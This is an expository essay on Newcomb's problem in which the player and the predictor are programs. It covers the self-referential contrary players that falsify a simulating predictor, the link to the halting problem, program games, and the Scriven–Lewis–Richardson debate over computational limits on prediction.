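# Newcomb's problem against a predictor that simulates the player: how a player can defeat the simulation, and what limits this

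## Newcomb's problem when player and predictor are programs

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally when the results of a choice are uncertain. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the player chooses, a predictor with a very good record has forecast the choice and prepared the opaque box to match: a million if the forecast was one-boxing, nothing if it was two-boxing. The player knows all of this except the forecast itself. The four possible outcomes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lays them out, are these:

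| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people divide about evenly over which choice it is. Most discussions of the problem leave open how the predictor makes its forecast. If it runs a copy of the player, the player may be able to run the predictor too, learn the forecast, and do the opposite.

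### The case for each choice

The argument for two-boxing compares the rows of the table one column at a time. In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, and the player can't change the contents of a box that the predictor has already closed. Causal decision theory generalizes this argument by rating acts according to what they cause. If the player thinks the opaque box is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. The act has no influence on p, so p is the same in both sums and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any p.

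Evidential decision theory rates an act by what one should expect given that one does it. Here the predictor's accuracy enters. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes R for the probability of a correct forecast and takes it to be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Then:

- one-boxing is worth 1,000,000R;
- two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R).

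The first sum is larger whenever R exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At R = 0.9, the first sum is $900,000 and the second is $101,000. The threshold depends on the ratio of the prizes. With $10,000 in the opaque box instead of a million, it rises to 0.55. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Neal, who favors taking both boxes in the ordinary case, doubts this and thinks many people would still take one.

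One-boxers often point out that they end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists usually reply that the problem is odd because it rewards irrationality, and that a rational person might well cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand even though the act itself is irrational.

Whether one-boxers end up richer depends on how the predictor works. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, imagines imposing either causal or evidential decision theory on a whole population and comparing the average winnings. Let Δ be the amount by which following causal rather than evidential theory raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast. Causal theory earns more if Δ is below the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 with Newcomb's figures. If the predictor uses only facts that the player's decision theory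 cannot affect, such as age or education, then Δ = 0 and two-boxers do better. If the decision theory completely determines the forecast, then Δ = 1 and one-boxers do much better. A predictor that runs the player's own reasoning also gives Δ = 1, at least when the player does not try to defeat the simulation.

### The game as code

*What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post from 2010 on the forum LessWrong, reduces the game to a few lines. The player is a program, agent(), which returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. The rest of the game is another program, world(), which returns the player's winnings. In ordinary Python it comes to this:

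```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The function world() calls agent() twice. The first call is the prediction, which determines what goes into the opaque box, and the second is the choice. If agent() returns 1, box2 gets 1,000,000, the last line adds nothing, and the total is $1,000,000. If agent() returns 2, box2 gets 0 and the total is $1,000.

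The other two outcomes in the table are now impossible. To collect $1,001,000, agent() would have to return 1 on the first call and 2 on the second, and a deterministic program given the same input both times cannot do that. Simulating a program here means running a copy of it on the same input to find out what it does. The copy gives the right answer because it carries out the same steps.

A predictor doesn't have to work this way. Neal discusses a game-show oracle who asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student and, if she says yes, predicts that she will two-box because most such students do. The oracle knows nothing about how this particular contestant will reason. But Neal argues that a predictor has to simulate the player's thoughts to be nearly perfectly accurate.

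The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had argued something similar in a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. A player can base the choice on anything. In Aaronson's example, the player remembers a disliked camp counsellor, counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and one-boxes because 27 is odd. To predict that choice reliably, the predictor must also get the memory right. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it could predict anything else about the player. A commenter objected that the predictor might need only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the player decides which part matters. I find that reply stronger for a player who sets out to be difficult, the more interesting case here, than for the average contestant.

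Giving the copy the same input as the player is also demanding. If the player consults a clock, a friend or a coin, the copy must receive the same reading, advice or toss. Aaronson therefore supposes a predictor that simulates the player's surroundings as well.

In the code above the predictor is merely a line in world(), so there is nothing for the player to outwit. Giving the predictor a program of its own changes that:

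```
def world():
    forecast = predictor(agent_code)
    box2 = 1000000 if forecast == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (1000 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Here agent_code is the text of the player's program. If predictor() runs that text and returns the result, the game is the same as before. But predictor() might cut the run short, analyze the text without running it, or make a wrong prediction, so all four cells of the table are possible again. Since predictor() is now a program, a player who knows its text can run it.

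### Running, halting and proving

A program halts on an input if it finishes and gives an output after finitely many steps; otherwise it runs forever. For example, a program that repeatedly subtracts 1 from its input and stops when it reaches exactly 0 halts on 5 but runs forever on −1. If a predictor simulates a player that never halts, the predictor never halts either, and nobody fills the box. The predictor cannot always check for this in advance, because no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* proves this result.

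In practice, a predictor can ensure that it always finishes by limiting how many steps of the player's program it simulates. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure (2011)* describes a test that runs many randomly sampled programs, some of which never halt. The test discards any program that exceeds a fixed amount of computation, on the grounds that in practice a program that runs too long is as useless as one that runs forever. A predictor with such a limit cannot distinguish a player that would have answered one step after the limit from one that would never have answered.

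A predictor with a step limit can return "one", "two" or no forecast, and the classic statement of the problem doesn't specify what happens in the last case. The problem therefore needs a rule, here called the predictor policy, that determines what goes into the opaque box for each of these results. The theory of program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's, needs a similar convention. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma (2022)* assumes either that the programs halt or that failure to halt counts as some default move, such as defecting.

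A predictor can sometimes prove what a program will return without running it. Consider a player that counts to a trillion and then returns 1. A simulator has to run the whole count, but someone reading the code can prove in a few lines that the count ends and the output is 1. A predictor can automate this with proof search, going through possible proofs, usually from shortest to longest and up to some maximum length, until it finds one that establishes what the player returns. This can take far less computation than simulation when the program has a simple structure. When there is no shortcut, the search may have to fall back on the record of the run itself. As the researcher Wei Dai pointed out in a discussion of these problems, such a record is also a proof, with a length proportional to the running time.

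Players can also search for proofs. The agent() in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* looks for theorems of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U" and performs the action with the highest U it has found. In the first version of the game, it can easily prove, without looking inside agent(), that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and returning 2 yields 1,000, so it one-boxes.

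In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, so for a player who two-boxes, the statement "if the player one-boxes, the winnings are zero" is true. Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, warns that a program with a badly arranged search could prove this useless statement early and act on it by two-boxing, which makes it true. Correct reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee a good decision, because the order in which the program finds its proofs also matters.

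### How a program can use its own code

To run the predictor on itself, a player has to supply its own text as the input. This seems impossible at first, because a program that contained a full copy of itself would need another copy inside that copy, and so on without end.

The solution is to use the same text twice, once as an instruction and once as material to copy. Finlayson's lecture notes, *Recursion Theorem*, give an English example, which consists of the instruction "Print out two copies of the following, the second one in quotes:" followed by the same words in quotation marks. Anyone who carries out the instruction produces exactly the text they started from. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine.

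The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can do more with its text than print it. Take any program T with two inputs, the code of some program M and an ordinary input x. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees a program R, with x as its only input, such that

R(x) = T(code of R, x).

*Recursion Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2025) explains that one may write programs as though the language had an instruction, GetSelf, that fetches the program's own code. Its example is the factorial. Let T take a program M and a number x as inputs. T outputs 1 if x is 0, and otherwise runs M on x − 1 and multiplies the result by x. If M always outputs 3, then T outputs 3x for any x above 0. The theorem guarantees that there is a program R that does what T does when M is R itself, so R(3) = 3 × R(2) = 3 × 2 × R(1) = 3 × 2 × 1 × R(0) = 6.

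R consists of three pieces, A, B and T, which run in that order. A prints the code of B and T. B uses this text to construct the code of a program that prints it, which is A, and puts that code in front of the text. The result is the complete code of R, which T takes as input along with x. The construction involves no infinite nesting. Nothing restricts what T does with the code, so T can pass it to a predictor. Writers on program games often skip the construction and give each program access to its own source, since the results are the same.

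### Three things a player might want

A player who can run the predictor on itself could be trying to make the forecast false, to prevent the predictor from reaching one, or to win as much money as possible. These goals are easy to confuse, but a player can achieve one without achieving the others.

A false forecast can give the player the highest payoff or the lowest. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing and the player takes both boxes, the player gets $1,001,000. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing and the player takes only the opaque box, the player gets nothing. A player who always contradicts the forecast gets one of these two payoffs, depending on which forecast the predictor makes.

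If a predictor announces only what it can correctly derive, a contrary player can prevent it from making a prediction but can't make it announce something untrue. As Vladimir_Nesov notes, predictions become impossible, and the predictor may not make any. This can happen even when the predictor understands the player. The discussion under the title *Newcomb's paradox assumes the halting problem is decidable* includes the case of a predictor that knows the player will do the opposite of whatever it states, and so has no correct action to state. A player who takes both boxes then gets $1,000 if the predictor's policy is to leave the opaque box empty when it can't predict, and $1,001,000 if its policy is to fill it. Nozick stipulated an empty box for players who choose at random.

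A player whose program plainly returns 1 is completely predictable and still collects $1,000,000. Outwitting the predictor can add at most $1,000 to that. If a player instead uses a scheme that ends in two-boxing and leaves the opaque box full with probability q, the average winnings are $1,000 + $1,000,000q, which is more than $1,000,000 only if q is above 0.999.

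## Doing the opposite of what the predictor says

A player who can run the predictor needs only a few lines of code to make its forecast false:

```
def contrary():
    forecast = predictor(my_code)
    return 1 if forecast == 2 else 2
```

Here my_code is the text of contrary(), which the program can obtain by Kleene's recursion theorem. The program runs the predictor on this text, then returns 1 if the forecast is two-boxing and 2 otherwise. Vladimir_Nesov calls this a diagonal step, in which the player checks whether the predictor reaches a conclusion about the player's action and, if so, does the opposite.

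Suppose world() runs the predictor on the text of contrary() and gets the answer 1, so the opaque box now holds a million dollars. When contrary() starts, it runs the same program on the same text, also gets 1, and returns 2, which makes the forecast false. If the predictor's answer is 2 instead, contrary() returns 1, and the forecast is false again. So any predictor that halts with a forecast of this player is wrong.

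This strategy works however the predictor reaches its answer, whether by analyzing the text, looking up similar players in a table, or guessing, as long as it gives the same answer on both runs. But the player needs the predictor's actual code and enough computing power to finish running it.

For example, suppose a predictor simulates the player for a million steps and forecasts two-boxing if the player hasn't finished by then. In that simulation, contrary() can't finish within the limit. If it did, the predictor would have simulated every step of contrary(), and so would take at least as many steps as contrary() does. But contrary() runs the whole predictor and then acts on its forecast, so it must take more steps than the predictor. The predictor therefore reaches its limit and forecasts two-boxing, and contrary() eventually reads that forecast and takes one box. Without the limit, the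 predictor would never answer, because each program would be waiting for the other to finish.

### The halting problem

The same reasoning proves that no program can solve the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual modern version of the proof. Suppose some procedure correctly decides, for any program and input, whether the program halts on that input. We could then build a program q that takes the text of any program p as input and uses the procedure to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If p halts, q loops forever, and if p doesn't halt, q halts. When q is given its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it doesn't halt, so the procedure can't exist.

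If we replace "halts" and "runs forever" with "one-boxes" and "two-boxes", q becomes the contrary player. The conclusion is weaker, though, because the halting proof assumes a procedure that is right about every program and derives a contradiction, while a predictor in Newcomb's problem only needs a very good record. It can be wrong about a contrary player without any contradiction. The contrary player's choice is also decidable, because the player halts after the predictor answers, and anyone who waits can see which boxes it takes.

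Hamkins and Nenu point out that Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which most textbooks credit with the halting proof, contains neither the halting problem nor this proof. Turing's machines print the digits of a number and ideally run forever, and the word "halt" doesn't occur. Turing did prove that no machine can decide whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol, an equivalent problem. Kleene published the self-referential proof in 1952, and the logician Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

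They also quote an older remark by Aaronson, who connects the proof with an old argument that perfect introspection is impossible, because if you could work out what you were going to do in ten seconds, you could then do something else.

### Why reversing the answer doesn't help

Analyzing the text of contrary() and correcting the forecast doesn't help the predictor, because the correction is part of the program that contrary() runs. Suppose the predictor starts with a forecast of one-boxing. That forecast would lead the player to take both boxes, so the predictor switches it to two-boxing. When contrary() runs the predictor's program, it runs the switch too, reads the final forecast, and takes one box. If the predictor switches again, its forecast is back to one-boxing, and the player takes both.

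However many times the predictor switches its forecast, the player does the opposite of the final one, so a forecast of either 1 or 2 will be wrong. If the predictor keeps switching until the forecast and the choice agree, it never stops.

A different predictor, B, can correctly predict the player who contradicts predictor A. B runs A and returns the opposite of A's answer. This works because the player runs A's code, not B's. Another player can contradict B in the same way, by running B's code and doing the opposite of what it predicts.

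### Which player defeats which predictor

Two statements about predictors and players sound as if they conflict, but both are true:

- For every predictor that always answers, there is a player it gets wrong.
- For every player that halts, there is a predictor that gets it right.

The contrary player written for a given predictor proves the first statement. Two simple predictors prove the second, one that always forecasts one-boxing and one that always forecasts two-boxing. Any player that halts either one-boxes or two-boxes, so one of these predictors is right about it, even though neither examines the player. A player that doesn't know which of them filled the box can't defeat both, because its choice can't depend on code it hasn't seen.

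If the player receives the predictor's code as an input, a single program can defeat every predictor that answers, by running that code and doing the opposite. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, describes such a program in a setting where two machines each receive the other's description. Whenever the opponent's computation halts, this machine halts with a different output. Rubinstein also describes a machine that correctly predicts every opponent, halting exactly when the opponent does and with the same output. Both machines can exist because neither halts when they play each other.

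Philosophers have discussed contrary players in connection with determinism. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael considers an intelligence that knows the position and momentum of every particle in a deterministic universe. Ismael argues that it is easy to show that a device that acts counter to any revealed prediction of its behavior is physically possible. The puzzle is what happens if the intelligence must reveal its prediction to the device.

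*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) distinguishes a predictor that is part of the universe from an observer outside it, who could in principle predict all the universe's future states. Newcomb's predictor is part of the player's universe, but if its forecast stays in a closed box and its code stays secret, the player has no more chance to contradict it than to contradict an outside observer.

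### What the contrary player earns

The contrary player gets $1,001,000 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing and nothing if it forecasts two-boxing. In the second case, taking both boxes would have earned $1,000.

Suppose the player meets many predictors, and a fraction a of them forecast one-boxing. Its average winnings are $1,001,000a:

| Share of predictors forecasting one-boxing | Contrary player's average |
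|---|---|
| 50% | $500,500 |
| 99% | $990,990 |
| 100% | $1,001,000 |

The contrary player does better than a plain one-boxer, who collects $1,000,000, only if a is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

The predictor's designer, not the player, controls which mistake the predictor makes. A designer who expects contrary players can make the predictor forecast two-boxing whenever the player's text includes a run of the predictor. contrary() will prove that forecast wrong every time by opening only one box, but the box will be empty and it will win nothing. The same happens with the predictor that has the million-step limit, because it forecasts two-boxing when it reaches the limit. If it forecast one-boxing there instead, contrary() would collect $1,001,000.

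### Machines that play against machines

Economists encountered contrary programs when they asked whether a machine could play games rationally. The first part of *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore, 1987) discusses unresolved problems in the foundations of game theory, and the second part (Binmore, 1988) explores what it would mean to treat rational players as computing machines. Rubinstein borrows Binmore's strong assumption that each player has access to a full description of the other, as if it were "written on his forehead". The description is an algorithm that takes the opponent's algorithm as input and produces an action. If both players follow the obvious plan of working out what the opponent will do and then choosing the best reply, neither finishes.

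*Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (Anderlini, 1990) proves that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. Turing machines are idealized computers with a finite program and unlimited memory. In the paper, they receive all the relevant information as input and then play a game in normal form, where each player chooses once without seeing the other's move. The result still holds if all the machines considered are economic optimizers.

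An example from Rubinstein's book shows how an opponent can bring this about. The table gives the first player's payoffs:

| First player's action | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 2 |

The best reply to a is a, and the best reply to b is c. If either player's machine never halts, that player plays b by default. Since b is never the best reply, the first player's machine must halt and return a or c to do well. The opponent's machine runs it and plays b if it returns a, or a if it returns c, so the first player's choice is wrong either way.

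With other defaults, the contrary opponent can be harmless. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to go to the same event, though each prefers a different one. Suppose both have the same event as their default. A machine that simulates its opponent and copies the result always makes the best reply. If the simulation never ends, neither machine halts, and both people go to the default event together. Rubinstein shows more generally that if the two defaults are best replies to each other, each player has a machine that always makes the best reply. He doubts that the cases where no such machine exists matter much for economics, and finds simpler limits on time, machine size and calculation more interesting.

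### Repeated games

In all these examples, at least one player can inspect the other's program. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, instead study two players who repeat the same game forever, with later payoffs counting for less. A strategy is computable if a Turing machine can calculate each move from the moves so far. For a large class of games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Nachbar and Zame prove that some computable strategies have no computable best response. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games*, explain that a best response does exist, but no program can play it.

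The proof uses two sets of programs that no program can reliably tell apart. Each program is assigned a number. Set A contains every number n for which program n, run on the input n, halts with output 0. Set B contains every n for which it halts with any other output. Suppose a program k always halts, returning 1 for every member of A and 0 for every member of B. If k returns 1 when run on its own number, its output isn't 0, so k belongs to B and should have returned 0. If it returns 0, k belongs to A and should have returned 1. Both answers are wrong, just as any prediction about the contrary player is wrong, so k can't exist.

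Roughly, a strategy can use this to test its opponent. It treats the opponent's move in round n as a guess about whether n is in A or B. In later rounds it runs program n for more and more steps, and it punishes the opponent if the guess turns out to be wrong. An opponent that never guessed wrong would do best, but no program can achieve this. The strategy is computable because it runs only finitely many steps before each move.

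Dargaj and Simonsen show that when players care about their long-run average payoff, a game allows this exactly when the responding player can sometimes earn more than their minmax payoff. That is the payoff from their best reply to the opponent's most damaging action. Rock-paper-scissors fails this condition because every move has a winning reply, so a program can compute the opponent's next move and beat it.

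The problem doesn't arise in a single round of Newcomb's problem, because a program that halts can earn only one of four amounts against a given predictor. At least one such program therefore earns as much as any other can, though it may be difficult to find.

### Learning to predict an opponent

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, reach a similar conclusion without arguing from computability. Their main example is matching pennies, in which two players each turn up one side of a coin. Player A wins if the sides match, and player B wins otherwise. The contrary player in effect plays Newcomb's problem as player B, caring only about a mismatch.

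In Foster and Young's version, the prizes are things like an ice cream cone or a bag of chips, so neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome. The formal model adds a small random amount to each payoff once, before play begins, and each player knows only their own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, repeat the game forever, and learn about each other only by watching the moves.

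If A expects B to play tails, A will play tails. If B predicts this, B will play heads, and A's prediction is wrong. Both could predict well only if at least one of them played at random. But a rational player randomizes only when two actions are worth exactly the same to them, and with randomly adjusted payoffs the probability of an exact tie is zero. This argument assumes that players care only about the current round, but Foster and Young extend it to players who also care about the future. Their theorem covers two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium involves randomizing over all the actions. If the random adjustments are small enough, at least one player never learns to predict, for almost all payoffs.

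Here too, a forecast changes the behavior it predicts. But the players don't read each other's code, and more computing power wouldn't help them predict each other. Foster and Young note that an onlooker might still find regularities in the players' average behavior. The theorem also doesn't cover Newcomb's problem, where the player can win a million dollars by being predictable.

### Is Newcomb's problem a liar paradox?

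Some philosophers think the standard problem already contains the contrary player's self-reference. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, compares it to the liar paradox, the sentence that says of itself that it is not true. The comparison rests on two statements:

- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together they imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose. Slezak concludes that the problem is incoherent and neither choice is right. According to *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (2006), Sorensen, Priest, and Maitzen and Wilson also hold versions of this "no box" view.

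The trouble is the first statement, which isn't part of Newcomb's problem. A player who knew the forecast could follow any of four rules:

| Player's rule | Forecasts that would be correct |
|---|---|
| Take one box whatever the forecast | One-boxing |
| Take both boxes whatever the forecast | Two-boxing |
| Do what the forecast says | Either |
| Do the opposite | Neither |

Only the last rule produces the contradiction, and only if the predictor has to be right about this particular player. The demon in Slezak's version is right only 95 percent of the time, so it could be wrong about anyone who follows that rule. In the standard problem, the player can't follow the rule because the forecast is hidden.

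Slezak also argues more broadly that the player's deliberation is a game against oneself, because the player decides by thinking about what the predictor will predict, and that prediction depends on what the player decides. This is a difficulty for a player who insists on working out the prediction before choosing, but the usual arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing don't require that. The two-boxer compares the payoffs under each possible prediction without knowing which was made, and the one-boxer only needs to know how accurate the predictor is.

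Programs can also refer to themselves without paradox. Vladimir_Nesov describes a player that applies the diagonal step to its own reasoning. Before choosing, it checks whether its logical system proves that it won't take some action, and if so, it takes that action. If the system proves only true statements, no such proof can exist, because the player would make the proved statement false. The check therefore never finds one, and the player chooses normally. The check keeps the player from ruling out an action too early and then acting on the useless "if" statements about taking that action that would follow.

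Slezak's proposed experiment is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem is incoherent. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of having decided. A computer could use that signal to fill or empty the box before the person consciously chooses. Slezak says this would present the subject with exactly the same choice problem. If so, the problem can't be logically impossible, because a laboratory could set it up.

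## Which side can compute enough

A contrary player and a simulating predictor each have to finish running the other. Philosophers were arguing about whether both can succeed at once a few years before Nozick published Newcomb's problem.

### Scriven's argument

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a certain kind of person is unpredictable, however much the predictor knows about them. Scriven started from predictions that defeat themselves. Suppose an insurance agent refuses to sell a driver collision cover because of the driver's record. The driver can infer from the refusal that the agent expects another serious accident, and may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong. Scriven then imagined someone who works out the forecast without any such hint and sets out to falsify it.

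The proof has three premises:

1. The player chooses rationally between at least two actions and is able to take any of them.
2. The player wants to falsify any forecast of the choice. More exactly, surprising the predictor is worth more to the player than the difference between the best action and the worst.
3. The player knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything it implies about the choice before having to choose.

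Suppose the predictor's information implies a true forecast of the player's action. The player can derive the same forecast, by the third premise. The player then does something else, by the second premise, so the forecast is false. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false forecast or none, and that nobody can rationally predict the choice from it.

Psychologists already knew that announcing a forecast can spoil it, a problem a predictor can avoid by keeping the forecast secret. Scriven argues that a player can defeat the predictor even without an announcement: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." If the argument works, hiding the contents of the opaque box doesn't protect Newcomb's predictor.

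The second premise holds only for a player who values making the forecast false at more than the $1,000 in the visible box. A player who only wants money and learns that the opaque box is empty will take both boxes, as predicted.

Scriven also allows an exception, in which the player is wrong about what the predictor knows. Suppose the player finds and runs a program they believe is the predictor's, and it forecasts one-boxing, so they plan to take both boxes. If the program was a decoy, the real predictor can foresee this plan and leave the opaque box empty.

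### The hidden premise

Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven had assumed, without saying so, that the predictor and the player can both do enough calculation. If a predictor fails because it ran out of time, that shows only that this predictor was too weak. To show that the choice is unpredictable in principle, Scriven needs a predictor that can do enough calculation and still fails. The player must also be able to calculate enough to discover the forecast.

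But how much computation each side needs depends on how much the other side does. A player that calculates for longer takes longer to simulate, and so does a predictor. Scriven's argument works only if some pair of amounts would let both sides finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise. They see no reason to accept it, and they think that Scriven's conclusion, which it leads to, is a good reason to reject it.

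Two diagrams illustrate the point. In both, the horizontal axis shows how much calculation the player can do, and the vertical axis shows how much the predictor can do. The predictor finishes in a region toward the upper left, where it can do much more calculation than the player. The player finishes in a region toward the lower right. In the first diagram, which shows the Compatibility Premise as true, these regions overlap in the upper right, so both sides finish if both can do enough calculation. In the second diagram, the regions never overlap, however much calculation the two sides can do.

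Lewis and Richardson compare this to an arms race in which the arms each country needs depend on the arms the other has. The Compatibility Premise corresponds to the assumption that some pair of armament levels satisfies both countries.

They think the premise is easy to miss because the sentence "both can do enough to finish" has two meanings. For any given player, some predictor could compute enough, and for any given predictor, some player could, but this doesn't mean the two can compute enough against each other. Similarly, if two people compete to name the larger number, each can beat any number the other might name, but they can't both win.

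Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some player it can't predict, but they deny that there is one player whom no possible predictor could predict. They think Scriven really wanted the stronger conclusion. He came close to the weaker one when answering the objection that a better-informed predictor might succeed. He pointed out that Gödel's theorem shows that each system of a certain kind has some unprovable formula, however much one strengthens the system, not that a single formula is unprovable in every system. In the same way, each gain in knowledge makes some predictions possible while leaving others impossible.

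For programs, we can prove that the Compatibility Premise is false. Suppose a predictor finishes only when it has correctly derived the player's choice, and a contrary player finishes only when it has read that forecast and done the opposite. If both finished, the forecast would be both right and wrong, so they cannot both finish.

### An example with step counts

Suppose the predictor simulates the player to the end, using one step for each of the player's steps, and then needs 100 more steps to record its forecast. The player simulates the predictor in the same way and then needs 50 more steps to choose the opposite. Let m be the number of steps the predictor takes and n the number the player takes. If both finish, then

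m ≥ n + 100 and n ≥ m + 50.

Together these give m ≥ m + 150, which is impossible. Smaller overheads lead to the same contradiction if their total is more than zero.

Now give each side a limit. A player that reaches its limit takes a fallback action written into its program, and a predictor that reaches its limit guesses. If the predictor's limit is 1,000 steps, the result depends on the player's limit:

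| Player's limit | Steps the predictor needs | Steps the player needs | Who finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 900 | 950 | Predictor |
| 950 | 1,050 | 1,050 | Neither |
| 1,200 | 1,150 | 1,050 | Player |

With a limit of 800, the player runs out of steps before it learns the forecast. The predictor has enough steps to simulate this, including the fallback action, so its forecast is correct. The player gets $1,000,000 if its fallback is one-boxing and $1,000 if it is two-boxing. It would have earned the same by taking the fallback action immediately.

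With a limit of 1,200 steps, the player finishes but the predictor runs out of steps and has to guess. If the guess follows a rule in the predictor's code, such as "forecast two-boxing when out of steps", the player can work out the guess and do the opposite, as it did against the million-step predictor in the previous section. But Lewis and Richardson point out that this works only if the player can duplicate the guess. If the predictor tosses a coin that the player can't see, the player has to guess too, and its extra steps don't help.

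Neither side finishes if the player's limit is between 901 and 1,049 steps. The predictor then guesses, the player takes its fallback action, and the guess may be right by luck. Scriven doesn't count a lucky guess as a prediction, because nobody could have been confident in it beforehand, but in Newcomb's problem the guess still determines what is in the box.

In the usual story, the predictor has the advantage because it can start work long before the game. Suppose both sides have computers that run a million steps per second. If the predictor gets a day and the player gets an hour, the predictor has 86.4 billion steps and the player has 3.6 billion. The predictor can easily finish simulating the player, who would need a computer about 24 times as fast to match it.

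### A player without a limit

Scriven could avoid the Compatibility Premise by supposing that the player can do any amount of calculation and doesn't choose until it has finished. In the example, the player would take 50 steps more than the predictor's limit, whatever that limit was, such as 1,050 steps against a limit of 1,000. Lewis and Richardson agree that this player would be unpredictable in principle, because no finite limit would be high enough for the predictor.

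Lewis and Richardson reply that a player's capacity for calculation may have any limit, however high, but must have some limit. If a player could be unlimited, so could a predictor. Suppose two such opponents meet, and neither stops until it has finished. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, neither ever stops. An unlimited player would therefore have to be capable of endless calculation, and they don't accept that this is possible even in principle.

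This reply applies better to people than to programs. People get tired and die, but the contrary program in the previous section can be written without a step limit. It runs forever only against a predictor that would also run forever. Still, the reply shows that having no limit doesn't guarantee success, because a player that calculates forever never takes a box.

Scriven's third premise also rules out this kind of player, because it requires the player to finish before the time of choice. Lewis and Richardson note that a player with a deadline would have to be infinitely fast to be unlimited.

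### Does computing power matter?

Rummens and Cuypers argue that limits on calculation aren't the real source of the difficulty. In their version, the predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set time. The player sees the slip and later chooses the other number. If P is the prediction and A is the action, a correct prediction requires P = A. But the player makes A = not-P, so the predictor would need P = not-P, which has no solution, however fast its computer is.

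The outcome can still be predictable. If the predictor's rule is to write 0 when it can't find a correct answer, anyone who knows the rule can tell that it will write 0 and the player will choose 1. The predictor can reach the same conclusion, but if it wrote 1 instead, the player would choose 0.

Rummens and Cuypers consider three ways in which speed might matter:

- If both sides have finite speed, either could win, but we can always suppose that the player is faster.
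- If both are infinitely fast, the prediction switches back and forth forever.
- If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it can succeed, but only by waiting until the player has almost no time left to react, which hardly counts as predicting.

The set time for writing on the slip rules out such waiting.

Rummens and Cuypers's objection to Lewis and Richardson is weaker than it seems. They describe a race in which the predictor secretly revises its forecast each time the player reacts. Lewis and Richardson had already rejected that picture, because the player contradicts whichever forecast is final. Rummens and Cuypers also concede that when speeds are finite, every choice could be predicted by some possible predictor, as Lewis and Richardson maintained.

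The set time helps the player only because the player can read the slip, which takes a moment even if the predictor worked for a year. With a closed box, the player has to repeat the year's work, so the step counts matter again. This difference can decide who wins in Newcomb's problem, although Rummens and Cuypers regard it as insignificant because the player contradicts the forecast either way.

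### Predictors inside and outside the world

The distinction between inside and outside predictors explains why the equation can fail to have a solution. In a deterministic world, the initial state and the laws fix both the prediction P and the action A. An inside predictor's prediction is itself an event in that world, so P = A is a third condition on two quantities that are already fixed, and it may or may not hold. An outside observer makes a separate prediction, P*, which isn't an event in the world, and can work out A and set P* equal to it.

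A player can't set out to contradict the outside observer. All it knows about P* is that P* = A, so doing the opposite would require A = not-A. To contradict a forecast, the player needs an independent way to learn it, such as seeing it or knowing the facts that produced it.

Newcomb's predictor is part of the world it predicts, but so are people, and they predict many things successfully. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of astronomers calculating Jupiter's orbit, who can safely ignore the tiny gravitational effect that their physical activity has on the planet. A closed box is supposed to make the forecast's effect on the player similarly negligible. Perfect separation would require what the philosopher Karl Popper called a "one-way membrane", which Rummens and Cuypers say cannot physically exist, but a predictor can have a very good record without one.

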